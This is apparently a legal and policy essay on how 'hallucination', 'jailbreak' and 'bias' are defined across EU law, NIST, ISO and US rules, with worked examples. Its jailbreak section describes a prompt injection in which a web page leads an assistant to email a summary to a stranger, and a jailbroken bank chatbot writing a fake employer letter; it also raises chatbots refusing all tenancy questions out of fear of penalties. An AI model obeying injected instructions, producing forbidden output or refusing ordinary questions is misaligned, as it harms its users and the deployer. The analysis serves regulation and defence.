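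In 2024, Wachter and colleagues thought the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, was unlikely to apply to companies such as OpenAI, because a language model creates content and does not merely host it. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) shows that this prediction is out of date. The Act's strictest duties, which apply to very large platforms and search engines, include assessing systemic risks to fundamental rights. But as Wachter and colleagues noted, even these companies have no duty under the Act to monitor and correct false output.

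The revised Product Liability Directive will cover software put on the market after 9 December 2026, but it compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for money lost through bad advice. The European Commission has withdrawn its separate proposal for an AI liability directive. The tenant would therefore have to rely on national law. Her claim might be easier if she had used a chatbot on her landlord's website, as Jake Moffatt used the one on Air Canada's.

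### Can the pursuit of accuracy do harm?

Extending Article 15 to the tenant's chatbot would not be enough for Li and colleagues, who argue that regulators have inherited a narrow idea of hallucination as factual error. Their classification also includes flattery, oversimplification, false impressions of consensus and worse answers to badly spelled questions. For example, a chatbot might recommend a product with the correct name, price and link but still mislead a user who does not realise that the recommendation is an advertisement.

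The evidence that regulators take a narrow view is mixed. Data-protection authorities do concentrate on accuracy, but they have little choice, because that is the word the GDPR uses. The Swedish authority's guidance, which Li and colleagues cite, also recommends human review and confidence thresholds. Such thresholds can make a system withhold an answer when it is unsure, which is similar to one of Li and colleagues' own proposals, that systems should express uncertainty.

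Their wider definition would be hard to use in a law. A regulator can check a tenancy deadline against a statute but has no similar way to establish that a chatbot's praise was excessive. Misleading advertisements and flattery may need rules, but those rules would be clearer if they named each problem separately.

Li and colleagues call their second argument the "accuracy paradox". As a system improves, users trust individual answers because the average is good, and they check less, so the remaining errors are more likely to do damage. The conclusion depends on how much the system improves and how much checking declines. The share of answers that mislead someone is e × u, where e is the share of answers that are wrong and u is the share of those errors that users accept unchecked.

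| | Wrong answers per 1,000 | Errors accepted unchecked | Misleading answers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| Small improvement | 80 | 60% | 48 |
| Large improvement | 20 | 90% | 18 |

The small improvement increases the number of errors users accept, while the large one reduces it, even though users hardly check anything by then. Because u, the share of errors users accept, cannot exceed 100%, cutting errors to a fifth can increase the number accepted only if users originally accepted fewer than a fifth of them. The paradox is therefore possible but not inevitable. The calculation leaves out the possibility that people may start to use a system they trust for more serious decisions, which would support Li and colleagues' argument.

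The cited studies support the link between trust and checking better than they support the paradox as a whole. In one survey, office workers who had more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking. Another study scanned the brains of 54 people as they wrote essays and found weaker connectivity in those using an AI assistant than in those without one. It did not compare more and less accurate assistants, so it cannot show that greater accuracy does harm.

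Li and colleagues call accuracy "necessary, but insufficient", which is a more modest claim than the name of the paradox suggests. Applied to Article 15, their view would mean asking providers to declare how their system behaves when it is unsure, as well as its percentage of correct answers.

### A duty to avoid "careless speech"

Wachter and colleagues propose a new legal duty. They worry less about obvious inventions than about small errors and one-sided answers that only an expert would notice, which they call "careless speech". They expect the harm to build up slowly as false statements spread through schoolwork, research and reference sites, and then into the training data of later models.

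Their definition has two parts. The text must answer a factual question and present itself as authoritative or correct. It must also have at least one of seven defects:

- false or invented facts
- sources that represent only one viewpoint
- missing context
- no sign of uncertainty where there should be one
- no references
- references that do not come from the text cited
- inaccurate summaries of sources

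This covers failures that a definition based on false statements would miss, including the patient summary that left out a penicillin allergy. It also covers much else, including some correct answers. If the chatbot had told the tenant "30 days" without citing the statute, the answer would have been right but still careless. A duty to eliminate careless speech would therefore be impossible to meet, and Wachter and colleagues propose only a duty to minimise it.

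Existing law mostly imposes truth-related duties on particular groups. Advertisers must describe products accurately, and journalists, researchers and archivists have other duties related to truth. The European Court of Human Rights has held that people have no general right to be protected from false news. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights mainly binds public bodies, so it would seldom help someone suing an AI company.

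The most promising precedent they found is a German case about Google's autocomplete function. When people typed a businessman's name, Google suggested the words "fraud" and "Scientology", though neither association had a factual basis. He lost in two courts before the Federal Court of Justice agreed that the suggestions infringed his rights. The court reasoned that users expect a suggestion to have some real connection with the person, even if it comes from other people's searches.

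The ruling would help Holmen more than the tenant. The claim depended on damage to the man's reputation, and a wrong deadline doesn't damage anyone's. Google also had no duty to check suggestions in advance and had to act only once it knew about a violation. By the time the tenant could report the wrong deadline, she would have lost her case.

Under the proposed duty, providers would have to align their models with established facts, draw on a range of sources, and report publicly on how they did so. They would also have to involve the public, especially on contentious subjects.

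One objection is cost. A general chatbot answers questions on almost everything, and a small developer would find it harder than a large one to consult experts and the public on every contentious subject. Wachter and colleagues reply that the freedom to run a business can be limited in the public interest, as when EU judges upheld a requirement to test medicines for children. They concede that it would be hard to show that careless speech poses a comparable danger.

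A duty to tell the truth could also restrict access to information. The Charter protects incorrect statements as well as correct ones. A chatbot has no opinions to protect, but its users have a right to receive information. A provider afraid of penalties might make its chatbot refuse all questions about tenancy law. Wachter and colleagues recognise this danger in another context, warning that chatbots that refuse to discuss genocide can help to erase it from history.

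Somebody would also have to decide what is true. Wachter and colleagues say that no single public or private body should do so, and the duty they propose covers how a provider handles evidence rather than a list of approved facts. That makes sense for disputed history, and it would keep regulators from ruling on every answer. But a provider could use good sources, consult widely and publish its methods, and its chatbot could still tell the tenant 60 days. Where a statute gives a definite answer, a narrower duty to test the chatbot against the statute would probably protect her better.

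Falling error rates weaken the case for a new duty, but more for some products than for others. In 2024, Wachter and colleagues described language models as "incidental truth tellers" with no internal conception of confidence. That description is hard to reconcile with the low guessing rates that Artificial Analysis measured for some newer models. Others still guess often, so competition has not made every company cautious.

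Even a small error rate can affect many people. A service that answered a billion questions a day and got 0.1% of them wrong would give a million wrong answers daily. Better models also weaken the objection about cost, because a company whose chatbot already cites its sources and flags uncertain answers would have less to change.

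## How did "jailbreak" pass from phones to language models and into standards?

A jailbroken chatbot answers requests that its developer meant it to refuse. Its answers may be accurate, so legal rules about accuracy do little to prevent this failure.

The word "jailbreak" came to chatbots from smartphones. Apple designed the iPhone to run only applications it had approved for its App Store. Some owners altered the phone's firmware, its built-in software, to run other applications too, and called this "jailbreaking".

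### The copyright exemption for phones

It was unclear whether American owners could legally do this. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 law, prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, which include firmware. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain uses on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, asked for an exemption for jailbreaking, which Apple opposed.

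The Librarian of Congress granted the exemption in July 2010. The explanation in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2010) introduces the activity as "colloquially referred to as" jailbreaking and then uses the word freely, but the exemption itself does not contain it. The exemption covers programs that let phones run applications, only if the sole purpose of the circumvention is to make lawfully obtained applications work with the phone. Someone who altered an iPhone to run pirated games had jailbroken it in the ordinary sense but could not rely on the exemption.

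The Register relied mainly on fair use, the American doctrine that allows some uses of a work without the owner's permission. People who jailbroke their own phones did so privately and without commercial aims, and they typically changed fewer than 50 bytes of more than 8 million. Apple was worried about harm to its reputation and to the integrity of the iPhone "ecosystem", but the Register concluded that this kind of harm doesn't count against fair use.

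The exemption had other limits. It did not affect any other law that might restrict jailbreaking, and it did not protect businesses that offered circumvention as a service. But it has lasted. According to the final rule in the Federal Register (2024), the Librarian renewed it for another three years, along with every other existing exemption except one on video games for players with disabilities, which nobody had asked to renew.

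### From phones to chatbots

Within days of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people were using "jailbreaking" for prompts that got past its safeguards. Official documents soon reflected this use. A security researcher told the news site SecurityWeek that a January 2024 NIST report on attacks against AI mentioned "DAN", a jailbreak that ChatGPT users had shared widely.

IBM's guide *AI jailbreak* gives the phone meaning as the original one. The comparison is reasonable, since in both cases a user gets past a restriction that the maker imposed. But a phone owner makes a lasting change to her own device. Jailbreaking an online chatbot usually doesn't change the model, which runs on the company's computers, and the effect may end with the conversation.

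This difference seems to have mattered in 2024, when the Copyright Office considered AI under the same section of the law. Jonathan Weiss had asked for an exemption so that researchers could bypass access controls on generative AI platforms to study bias and share their methods. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), the Office refused. Its general counsel, Suzy Wilson, said an exemption would not solve the researchers' difficulties because they came from companies' terms of service and safety guidelines, not from technical protection measures. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* quotes the Register, Shira Perlmutter, who attributed the problems to "third-party control of online platforms".

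The reasons for the refusal were more favourable to researchers than the refusal itself. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Office clarified that using jailbreak prompts to bypass an AI system's guardrails does not, on its own, violate Section 1201. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* gives the same account. HackerOne sells security testing by outside hackers and so benefits from this interpretation, but its account fits Wilson's public explanation.

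Without an exemption, the ban would have covered phone jailbreaking, but in the Office's view it did not cover chatbot jailbreaks, so chatbot users did not need an exemption. This is probably because Apple's check controlled access to the firmware, whereas chatbot users already have access to the chatbot and the safeguards only limit its answers. A court could still disagree with the Office, and a company can close the account of a user who breaks its terms.

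### Jailbreaking and prompt injection

Simon Willison, a programmer who helped create the web software Django, coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022. He named it after SQL injection, an old attack in which a website treats text from a visitor as a command to its database. In March 2024, Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking.

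His definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking by what is under attack. Prompt injection attacks an application built with a language model by "concatenating untrusted user input with a trusted prompt constructed by the application's developer", or joining the two pieces of text. Jailbreaking attempts to defeat the safety filters built into the model itself.

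Suppose an assistant can summarise web pages and send emails. If it obeys an instruction on a page to email the summary to a stranger, that is prompt injection, and the user is the victim. The model may not have broken any safety rule, since sending the email would have been fine if the user had asked for it. If the user instead gets the assistant to write something its developer has forbidden, that is a jailbreak. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests more firmly may prevent the jailbreak but would do little to stop the email.

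Other organisations classify the two attacks differently. OWASP, the software-security foundation, and MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attacks, both treat jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, according to *The Terminology Problem Causing Security Teams Real Risks*, by the security company Pillar Security. Pillar accepts that this has some logic, because both attacks use specially written inputs. IBM's guide reverses the relationship and lists prompt injection as a technique for jailbreaking. As Pillar points out, a product advertised as offering "prompt injection protection" may or may not protect against jailbreaks.

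Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, objected that NIST's earlier report had wrongly made jailbreaking a subset of prompt injection. The next edition, NIST (2025), places both under a broader heading and defines prompt injection as an attack that exploits "the concatenation of untrusted input" with a prompt from someone more trusted, such as the application's designer.

That is very close to Willison's wording, including the unusual word "concatenation", so NIST probably took the definition from him, directly or through other researchers. It is less clear whether his criticism led to the new classification. NIST's online glossary now repeats the definition under *prompt injection*, so other writers can easily copy it.

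### What NIST means by a jailbreak

The 2025 edition defines a jailbreak as a "direct prompting attack intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". In such an attack, the attacker is the system's main user and works through ordinary access. Direct prompt injection is also a direct prompting attack, so a single attack can be both a jailbreak and a direct prompt injection.

NIST defines a jailbreak by the user's intention, not the result, so a failed attempt still counts. If someone asks an innocent question and the model gives an answer it should have withheld, the safeguard has failed, but under this definition no jailbreak has occurred. A developer that counted only jailbreaks would miss these failures.

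The definition also depends on the owner's rules. Getting a violent story might require a jailbreak on a homework tutor for children but only an ordinary request on a tool for novelists. NIST deals with this by classifying the ways of getting round restrictions without specifying which restrictions a model should have.

Jailbreaks did not fit well into the three traditional kinds of security harm. An attacker can make a system unavailable, obtain private information from it, or violate its integrity, which NIST describes as forcing it to "misperform against its intended objectives". A jailbroken model may perform very well, but for a purpose its owner has prohibited. NIST therefore added a fourth kind of harm for generative AI, "misuse enablement", and classified jailbreaking under it.

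NIST uses a separate term, "fine-tuning circumvention", for removing a model's safeguards by training it further. Such training requires some control over the model, while a jailbreak requires only the ability to send it messages.

### The ISO standard, the Code of Practice and the Senate bill

ISO/IEC 27090, the international standard on AI security, covers a dozen or more threats, according to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*. The standard gives each about a page of advice on the consequences of an attack and on how to detect and mitigate it. ISO27001security's examples include data poisoning, evasion, model theft and prompt injection, but not jailbreaking. These are only examples, so the standard may still discuss jailbreaks, perhaps as a kind of evasion or prompt injection.

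Jailbreaks might receive less attention there because, according to ISO27001security, the standard deals with attacks that worry the owner of an AI system, not with the misuse of AI against other people. A jailbreak that makes a shop's chatbot insult customers is clearly the owner's problem, but if a criminal uses a jailbroken model to learn a new kind of fraud, the main victims are outsiders. A company could follow the standard closely without doing much to protect them.

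Measure 5.1 of the Code of Practice gives two examples of adversarial pressure, "jailbreaking" and fine-tuning attacks. The Code's list of risk sources includes "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails", which covers both and is therefore broader than NIST's definition of a jailbreak.

The Code does not define either phrase, but the European Commission's text contains a rule of interpretation that should help. Signatories agree to read all the measures in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risks. Under that rule, an attack that makes a model explain how to build a weapon matters a great deal, while one that makes it swear hardly matters, regardless of whether people call them jailbreaks.

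The word also appears in a U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). The bill would set up a federal testing program for advanced AI, with tests that "match or exceed anticipated real-world AI jailbreaking techniques". Its fifteen definitions include "deploy" but not "jailbreaking".

The omission may not matter much. The Department of Energy would have to design these tests, so no company would be fined for misunderstanding the phrase. The word "anticipated" also means that testers would have to consider methods attackers have not used yet, and a detailed definition could soon be out of date. It would be harder to decide how much testing is enough, since nobody can show that a test has matched every technique that might appear.

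| Text | Wording | Is "jailbreak" defined? | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's 2025 taxonomy | "Jailbreak" | Yes | Nobody, as it is voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | "Prompt injection", among other threats | Unclear | Organisations that choose or agree to follow it |
| Code of Practice | "Jailbreaking" and "adversarial removal of guardrails" | No | Signatories with the most advanced models |
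| S. 2938 | "AI jailbreaking techniques" | No | The Department of Energy, if the bill becomes law |
| AI Act, Article 15(5) | A description without the name | No | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest |

### Does Article 15(5) cover jailbreaks?

Article 15(5) of the AI Act applies only to high-risk systems, so it does not require anyone to protect an ordinary general chatbot from its users. It would apply to a bank's chatbot that interviewed loan applicants and scored their creditworthiness, because the Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use.

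Suppose the provider of such a chatbot has trained it never to produce false documents. An applicant jailbreaks it and asks for a convincing letter from an employer who does not exist, and the chatbot writes it.

In the European Commission's copy, Article 15(5) has three paragraphs. The first sets a general duty for high-risk systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit vulnerabilities to change a system's use, outputs or performance. The second requires technical solutions that suit the circumstances and the risks. The third lists problems that those solutions must address where appropriate: data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples or model evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

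The applicant has clearly altered the chatbot's use and its output. The difficulty under the general duty is whether she is an "unauthorised third party". In everyday language she may not be, because the bank invited her to use the chatbot and a third party is usually someone outside a relationship, such as a hacker with no account. The legislature could have written "any person" if it had wanted to include customers.

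But permission to use something for one purpose does not extend to every purpose. On this reading, the bank authorised the applicant only to answer questions about her finances, so she had no authorisation to remove the chatbot's restrictions. She is a third party because she is neither the provider nor the bank. Recital 76 of the Act gives this reading some support because it refers to "malicious third parties", which emphasises intention, but a recital cannot replace the wording of an article.

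The broader reading also fits the list better. Anyone who can send a message to a chatbot can try to mislead it, and most of those people are its legitimate users. If Article 15(5) excluded them, a provider could prepare for attacks from strangers and ignore the most likely source.

Nolte and colleagues reach a similar result with a different argument. They argue that jailbreaks belong under Article 15(5), which covers cybersecurity, because the attacker exploits a weakness to get past safety constraints. They read Article 15(4) as covering only unintended problems, so neither rule might cover a customer's deliberate jailbreak if customers do not count as third parties under Article 15(5).

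### Is obeying a forbidden request a mistake?

Jailbreaks seem closest to the list's entry for "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", after which the Act adds "adversarial examples or model evasion" in brackets. These terms come from research on classifiers, where there is a right answer and a tiny change to a picture can make a program identify the wrong object.

If "mistake" has that meaning, the false letter is not a mistake, because the chatbot interpreted the request correctly and carried it out competently. The case would be easier if the applicant had tricked the chatbot into giving her a higher credit score than her finances justified, because the score would be wrong.

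The alternative is to judge the chatbot by what its provider trained it to do. By that standard it should have refused, so writing the letter was a mistake, however good the letter is. This argument is particularly strong if the system has a separate filter that sorts requests into permitted and forbidden ones. Such a filter is a classifier, so a jailbreak that gets past it causes a misclassification in the ordinary technical sense. It would be odd if the legal result depended on whether the provider built the safeguard as a separate filter or trained it into the main model.

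NIST's vocabulary supports each side in part. Its definition of an adversarial example includes inputs that cause "misbehavior" as well as misclassification, which is broad enough to support the letter's position. But NIST classified jailbreaks under misuse enablement, separately from attacks that make a system misperform.

"Model flaws" may be a better fit. Nolte and colleagues criticise the term as vague, with no established meaning in machine learning. They propose to read it as any flaw that allows somebody to exploit a weakness specific to AI. They would count a weakness as specific to AI if it would disappear when the AI model was replaced with a program that follows fixed rules. The bank chatbot's weakness passes this test, because nobody could persuade a fixed questionnaire to write a letter.

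The general duty requires an unauthorised third party but no mistake. The list requires a mistake or a model flaw but does not specify who is responsible for the attack. Either could therefore cover the false letter.

| | The applicant is an unauthorised third party | She is not |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the letter is a mistake or reveals a model flaw | The general duty and the list both apply | The list may still apply |
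| It is neither | The general duty applies | Neither applies |

The broader readings seem more convincing, because the narrow ones would leave a high-risk system exposed to the people who use it most. A provider could still object that the list only explains how to fulfil the general duty, so the limit to third parties applies to both. The outcome would then depend on the applicant's status.

The harmonised standard on cybersecurity could make this clearer in practice. The Commission's request to the European standards bodies includes cybersecurity specifications for AI systems, and Nolte and colleagues want the standards to define vulnerabilities and explain "model flaws". A standard that required providers to test for jailbreaks by customers would probably influence companies more than an argument about the word "mistake". But it could not change the meaning of the Act, and a court could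 still interpret the Act more narrowly.

The Act is clearer about the most advanced general-purpose models. Article 55 requires an adequate level of cybersecurity protection for them, and Recital 115 lists "circumvention of safety measures" among the threats, which Nolte and colleagues note corresponds directly to jailbreaking. The recital does not mention third parties or mistakes. The Code of Practice, however, covers jailbreaking in its commitment on safety measures, not the one on security, so documents about the same models differ on whether it is a safety or a security problem.

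### Who is liable when a jailbreak leads to harm?

A successful jailbreak does not prove that the provider broke Article 15(5), which requires only that technical solutions be appropriate. Nolte and colleagues point out that complete protection is impossible because attackers keep adapting. An authority would have to consider how serious the risks were and what protection was available at the time. A provider would struggle to show that its protection was appropriate if the first crude attempt got past it.

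Compensation depends partly on who suffered the harm. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer cannot reduce its liability for a defective product because a third party's actions contributed to the damage. Its liability can fall or disappear if the injured person was also at fault. If one person jailbreaks a defective model and injures another, the company therefore cannot reduce its liability by blaming the jailbreaker. If the jailbreaker is the one injured, the company may have a good defence.

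"Third party" is easier to apply here than in Article 15(5), because it means anyone other than the injured person and the manufacturer. It makes no difference whether the jailbreaker was an authorised customer. The victim still has to show that the product was defective, and the bank could not claim for money it lost because of the false letter, since the directive does not cover purely financial loss.

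When courts assess whether a product is defective, they consider how people could reasonably be expected to use it, as well as any relevant safety requirements, including those on cybersecurity. The spread of "jailbreak" into official documents could matter here, because a company that has signed the Code has promised that its safety measures will withstand jailbreaking sufficiently well. Such a company can hardly argue that it did not expect anyone to try. It could still argue that the attack was exceptional and that no reasonable safeguard would have stopped it.

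In a US lawsuit, OpenAI cited a user's conduct in its defence without relying on the word "jailbreak". The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued the company in August 2025. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied responsibility and pleaded that Raine's misuse or unauthorised use of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm. It pointed to its terms of use, which prohibit bypassing its protective measures. The family's lawyer replied that Raine had used ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act.

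That dispute is about causation, contract terms and product design, and a court could decide these issues without defining a jailbreak. If it adopted NIST's definition, it would have to establish that the user meant to get around a restriction. Asking again after a refusal might not prove this, because the user may only be trying to explain what they want.

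## What does "bias" mean in a statute, in a standard and in statistics?

"Bias" is harder for drafters to handle than "hallucination" or "jailbreak", which became common names for AI failures only recently. Statisticians, psychologists and lawyers had each given "bias" a meaning long before anyone sold AI hiring software. An employer may therefore truthfully call its software unbiased in one sense when it is clearly biased in another.

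### Statistics, psychology and law

In statistics, bias is the part of an error that does not average out. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high is biased, while one that reads too high on some days and too low on others, by similar amounts, is imprecise but unbiased. If θ is the true value and E[θ̂] is the average of many estimates of it, the bias is E[θ̂] − θ. This definition applies whether or not the error harms anyone.

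Engineers also use "bias" for two harmless things. Each unit of a neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, usually adds a constant called a "bias". A learning program also needs an "inductive bias", a set of assumptions that lets it generalize from limited examples, so a law against all bias in AI, read literally, would ban machine learning.

Psychologists use "bias" to mean a systematic tendency in human judgement, such as confirmation bias, the habit of noticing evidence for what one already believes. Automation bias is a tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it.

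In employment law, "bias" is mostly shorthand for discrimination, for which statutes have their own tests. The main US statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Applicants can bring two kinds of claim under it, according to the employment-law firm Ogletree Deakins. Disparate treatment means deliberately treating someone worse because of race or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice falls more heavily on a protected group, which can be unlawful even if the employer meant no harm. EU law similarly distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination.

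In a disparate-impact case, the applicants must first show that a particular practice causes the difference. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the applicants can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

For the first step, American employers and agencies have long used the four-fifths rule from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. If a group's selection rate is below 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate, the agencies generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact. This is only a rule of thumb. Under the Guidelines, a smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is statistically significant, and a larger one may not if only a few people applied.

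### What researchers meant by it

AI researchers adopted several of these meanings. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas, Daumé and colleagues (2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language-processing systems. They found that the papers' reasons for studying bias were often vague, and that many papers did not explain what harm it did or to whom. The methods often did not match the reasons. Thirty papers gave the unfair distribution of jobs, loans or other resources as a motive, but only four proposed a technique to address it. The largest group of techniques dealt with stereotypes.

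That survey describes the field before ChatGPT, but Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found similar problems in a later audit of 90 tests that use prompts to look for bias, *Evaluating Bias Evaluation in Language Models* (2023). The tests' designers often left it unclear what they were trying to measure, or measured something else. A regulator given a "bias score" from such a test would still have to ask what kind of harm a high score predicts.

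### A hiring tool with equal error rates

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply to an employer that screens applications with an AI tool. The tool selects 90% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 60 | 30 |
| Unqualified applicants | 40 | 70 |
| Qualified and selected | 54 | 27 |
| Unqualified and selected | 4 | 7 |
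| All selected | 58 | 34 |
| Share of those selected who are qualified | 93% | 79% |

The ratio of the two selection rates is 34/58, or 0.59. This is well below 0.8, so it would be evidence of adverse impact under the four-fifths rule, and with 200 applicants the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But a researcher who compared error rates would find no bias, because in both groups the tool wrongly rejects 10% of the qualified applicants and wrongly accepts 10% of the unqualified ones.

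Both calculations are right. The four-fifths rule compares everyone in group A with everyone in group B, while the error-rate test compares only people with the same qualifications. Let p be the share of a group that is qualified, t the share of qualified applicants that the tool selects, and f the share of unqualified applicants it selects. The group's selection rate is pt + (1 − p)f. If t and f are the same for both groups, the gap between their selection rates is (p_A − p_B)(t − f), which here is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The gap disappears only if the same share of each group is qualified or the tool is no better than chance.

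A more accurate tool would lower the ratio further. A perfect one would select 60 people from group A and 30 from group B, a ratio of 0.5. To get above 0.8 while selecting 58 people from group A, the employer would have to select 47 from group B, 13 more than before. The tool missed only three qualified people in that group, so at least ten of the 13 would be unqualified. The share of group B's unqualified applicants who are selected would rise from 10% to at least 24%.

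Other measures give different results. Only 79% of the tool's choices from group B are qualified, so a manager has less reason to trust them than its choices from group A. Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues showed in 2016 that when the share of qualified people differs between groups, an imperfect tool cannot have both equal error rates and equally reliable selections. A statistician might instead treat the number selected as an estimate of the number qualified. That estimate is two too low for group A and four too high for group B, so in this sense the tool is slightly biased in favour of group B.

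All of these results depend on who counts as "qualified". The employer may have trained and tested the tool on past managers' ratings, and the managers may have wrongly rated 20 qualified people in group B as unqualified. If so, group B has 50 qualified members. The tool selects 29 of them (the 27 in the table and two of the 20 underrated people), or 58%, compared with 90% of the qualified applicants in group A. The error rates looked equal only because the ratings were wrong. A check against the four-fifths rule would have shown a gap that needed explaining, but not its cause.

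### How standards separate bias from unwanted bias

ISO's AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, defines bias as a "systematic difference in treatment" of certain objects, people or groups compared with others. Treatment includes predictions and decisions. The definition comes from a 2021 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 24027, *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making*.

This definition is neutral, since it also covers a spam filter, which systematically treats some emails differently from others. The hiring tool seems to fit the definition because its decisions favour group A overall, although its provider could reply that the tool treats equally qualified people alike. TR 24027 describes ways to measure both selection rates and error rates, but as a technical report it contains no requirements.

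The report also covers the older senses of the word. The table of contents of the European edition, CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* (2023), lists statistical bias under problems with data and automation bias under human cognitive biases.

Because "bias" alone can mean something harmless, drafters of standards add an adjective, as in the "unwanted bias" that ISO/IEC TS 12791 deals with. CEN-CENELEC adopted that standard in Europe as *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024). Classification means sorting cases into categories, and regression means predicting a number. The hiring tool is a classifier, so the standard applies to it, but the title would not cover a chatbot that writes job advertisements in language that discourages women from applying.

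The draft European standard on bias partly specifies who has to find the bias unwanted. According to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias*, the draft includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". (A deployer is the organisation that uses the system.) If the companies specified only equal error rates, the gap in selection rates would not be unwanted in this sense, even though it might be unlawful indirect discrimination. The abstract also contains the phrase "in the context of the AI Act", so the full text may require companies to take the legal prohibitions into account.

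The draft has no legal effect yet. DIN, the German standards institute, says its project began in November 2024 and still listed it as a project in July 2026.

NIST's *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (SP 1270, 2022) classifies bias by origin as systemic (from the practices of institutions), human, or statistical and computational. The managers' unfair ratings could be human or systemic bias, and the tool trained on those ratings would reproduce the pattern in its predictions. Engineers who checked only the calculations might find nothing wrong. NIST also accepts that nobody can reduce the risk of bias to zero.

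### The AI Act on biased data

The definitions in Article 3 of the AI Act, in AGORA's copy, do not include "bias", so its meaning has to come from the provisions that use it. From December 2027 at the earliest, Article 10(2)(f) will require providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and testing data for possible biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Point (g) will require them to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate the biases they find.

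The Act therefore covers only biases with certain consequences, which can involve either of the measures in the hiring example. A medical system that missed more skin cancers on dark skin than on light skin would endanger health through unequal error rates, even if it referred equal shares of both groups to a specialist. For the hiring tool, the gap in selection rates is the more obvious concern, and the provider would have to examine why its data showed twice as many qualified people in group A. Article 10 sets no minimum ratio, and EU law allows a practice that disadvantages a group if the practice is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim.

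### Sensitive data and Article 4a

To make these comparisons, a provider has to know who belongs to which group. The GDPR generally prohibits the processing of "special categories" of data, such as data about ethnic origin, religion and health. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) treats this as a conflict between non-discrimination law and data-protection law. Article 10(5) of the original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias under strict conditions.

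In 2026 the legislature deleted that paragraph and inserted Article 4a, which also covers deployers of high-risk systems and both providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. Recital 9 gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits or licences, where bias can keep certain groups from using public services.

The European Commission had proposed to allow the processing where it was "necessary". The EU's data-protection bodies recommended in January 2026 that it should remain limited to what was strictly necessary, as the National Law Review reports. The Council and the Parliament both raised the threshold to strict necessity, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). A company must also meet six conditions:

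- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect it, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the company documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
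- Its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary.

The ban on access by other parties could make independent checks difficult. An employer that wanted an outside auditor to compare selection rates by ethnic group could not simply send over the applicants' files. It could send totals, such as 58 and 34, but then the auditor could not check how the employer had assigned people to groups. The employer may also have to collect the data again for the next test because of the deletion rule.

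The GDPR does not treat age and sex as special categories, so a company can compare men with women, or older applicants with younger ones, under the GDPR's ordinary rules and does not need Article 4a.

Article 4a allows testing, but the end of its second paragraph states that it creates no obligation to detect or correct bias. The provider of an ordinary chatbot may therefore look for bias but does not have to. Article 10 imposes a duty to do so on providers of high-risk systems, who can already use the permission to prepare, about a year before that duty starts.

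### Automation bias as a human fault

Article 14 of the AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk systems, uses "automation bias" to mean people's tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. Providers must supply their systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to remain aware of this tendency.

A recruiter who approved all 92 of the hiring tool's recommendations without opening an application would be showing automation bias, even if the tool had selected the same number from each group. The recruiter's behaviour and any bias in the training data would have to be corrected separately.

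Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that awareness of automation bias is enough, because a system's design and the circumstances of its use also cause people to rely on it too much. A recruiter with 30 seconds for each application may know about automation bias and still approve every recommendation. They also criticise the Act for focusing on providers. In the recruiter's case, the employer, not the provider, decides how much time is available.

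### Bias audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires a "bias audit" of certain automated hiring and promotion tools. An independent auditor must carry out the audit no more than a year before an employer uses the tool, and the employer must publish a summary.

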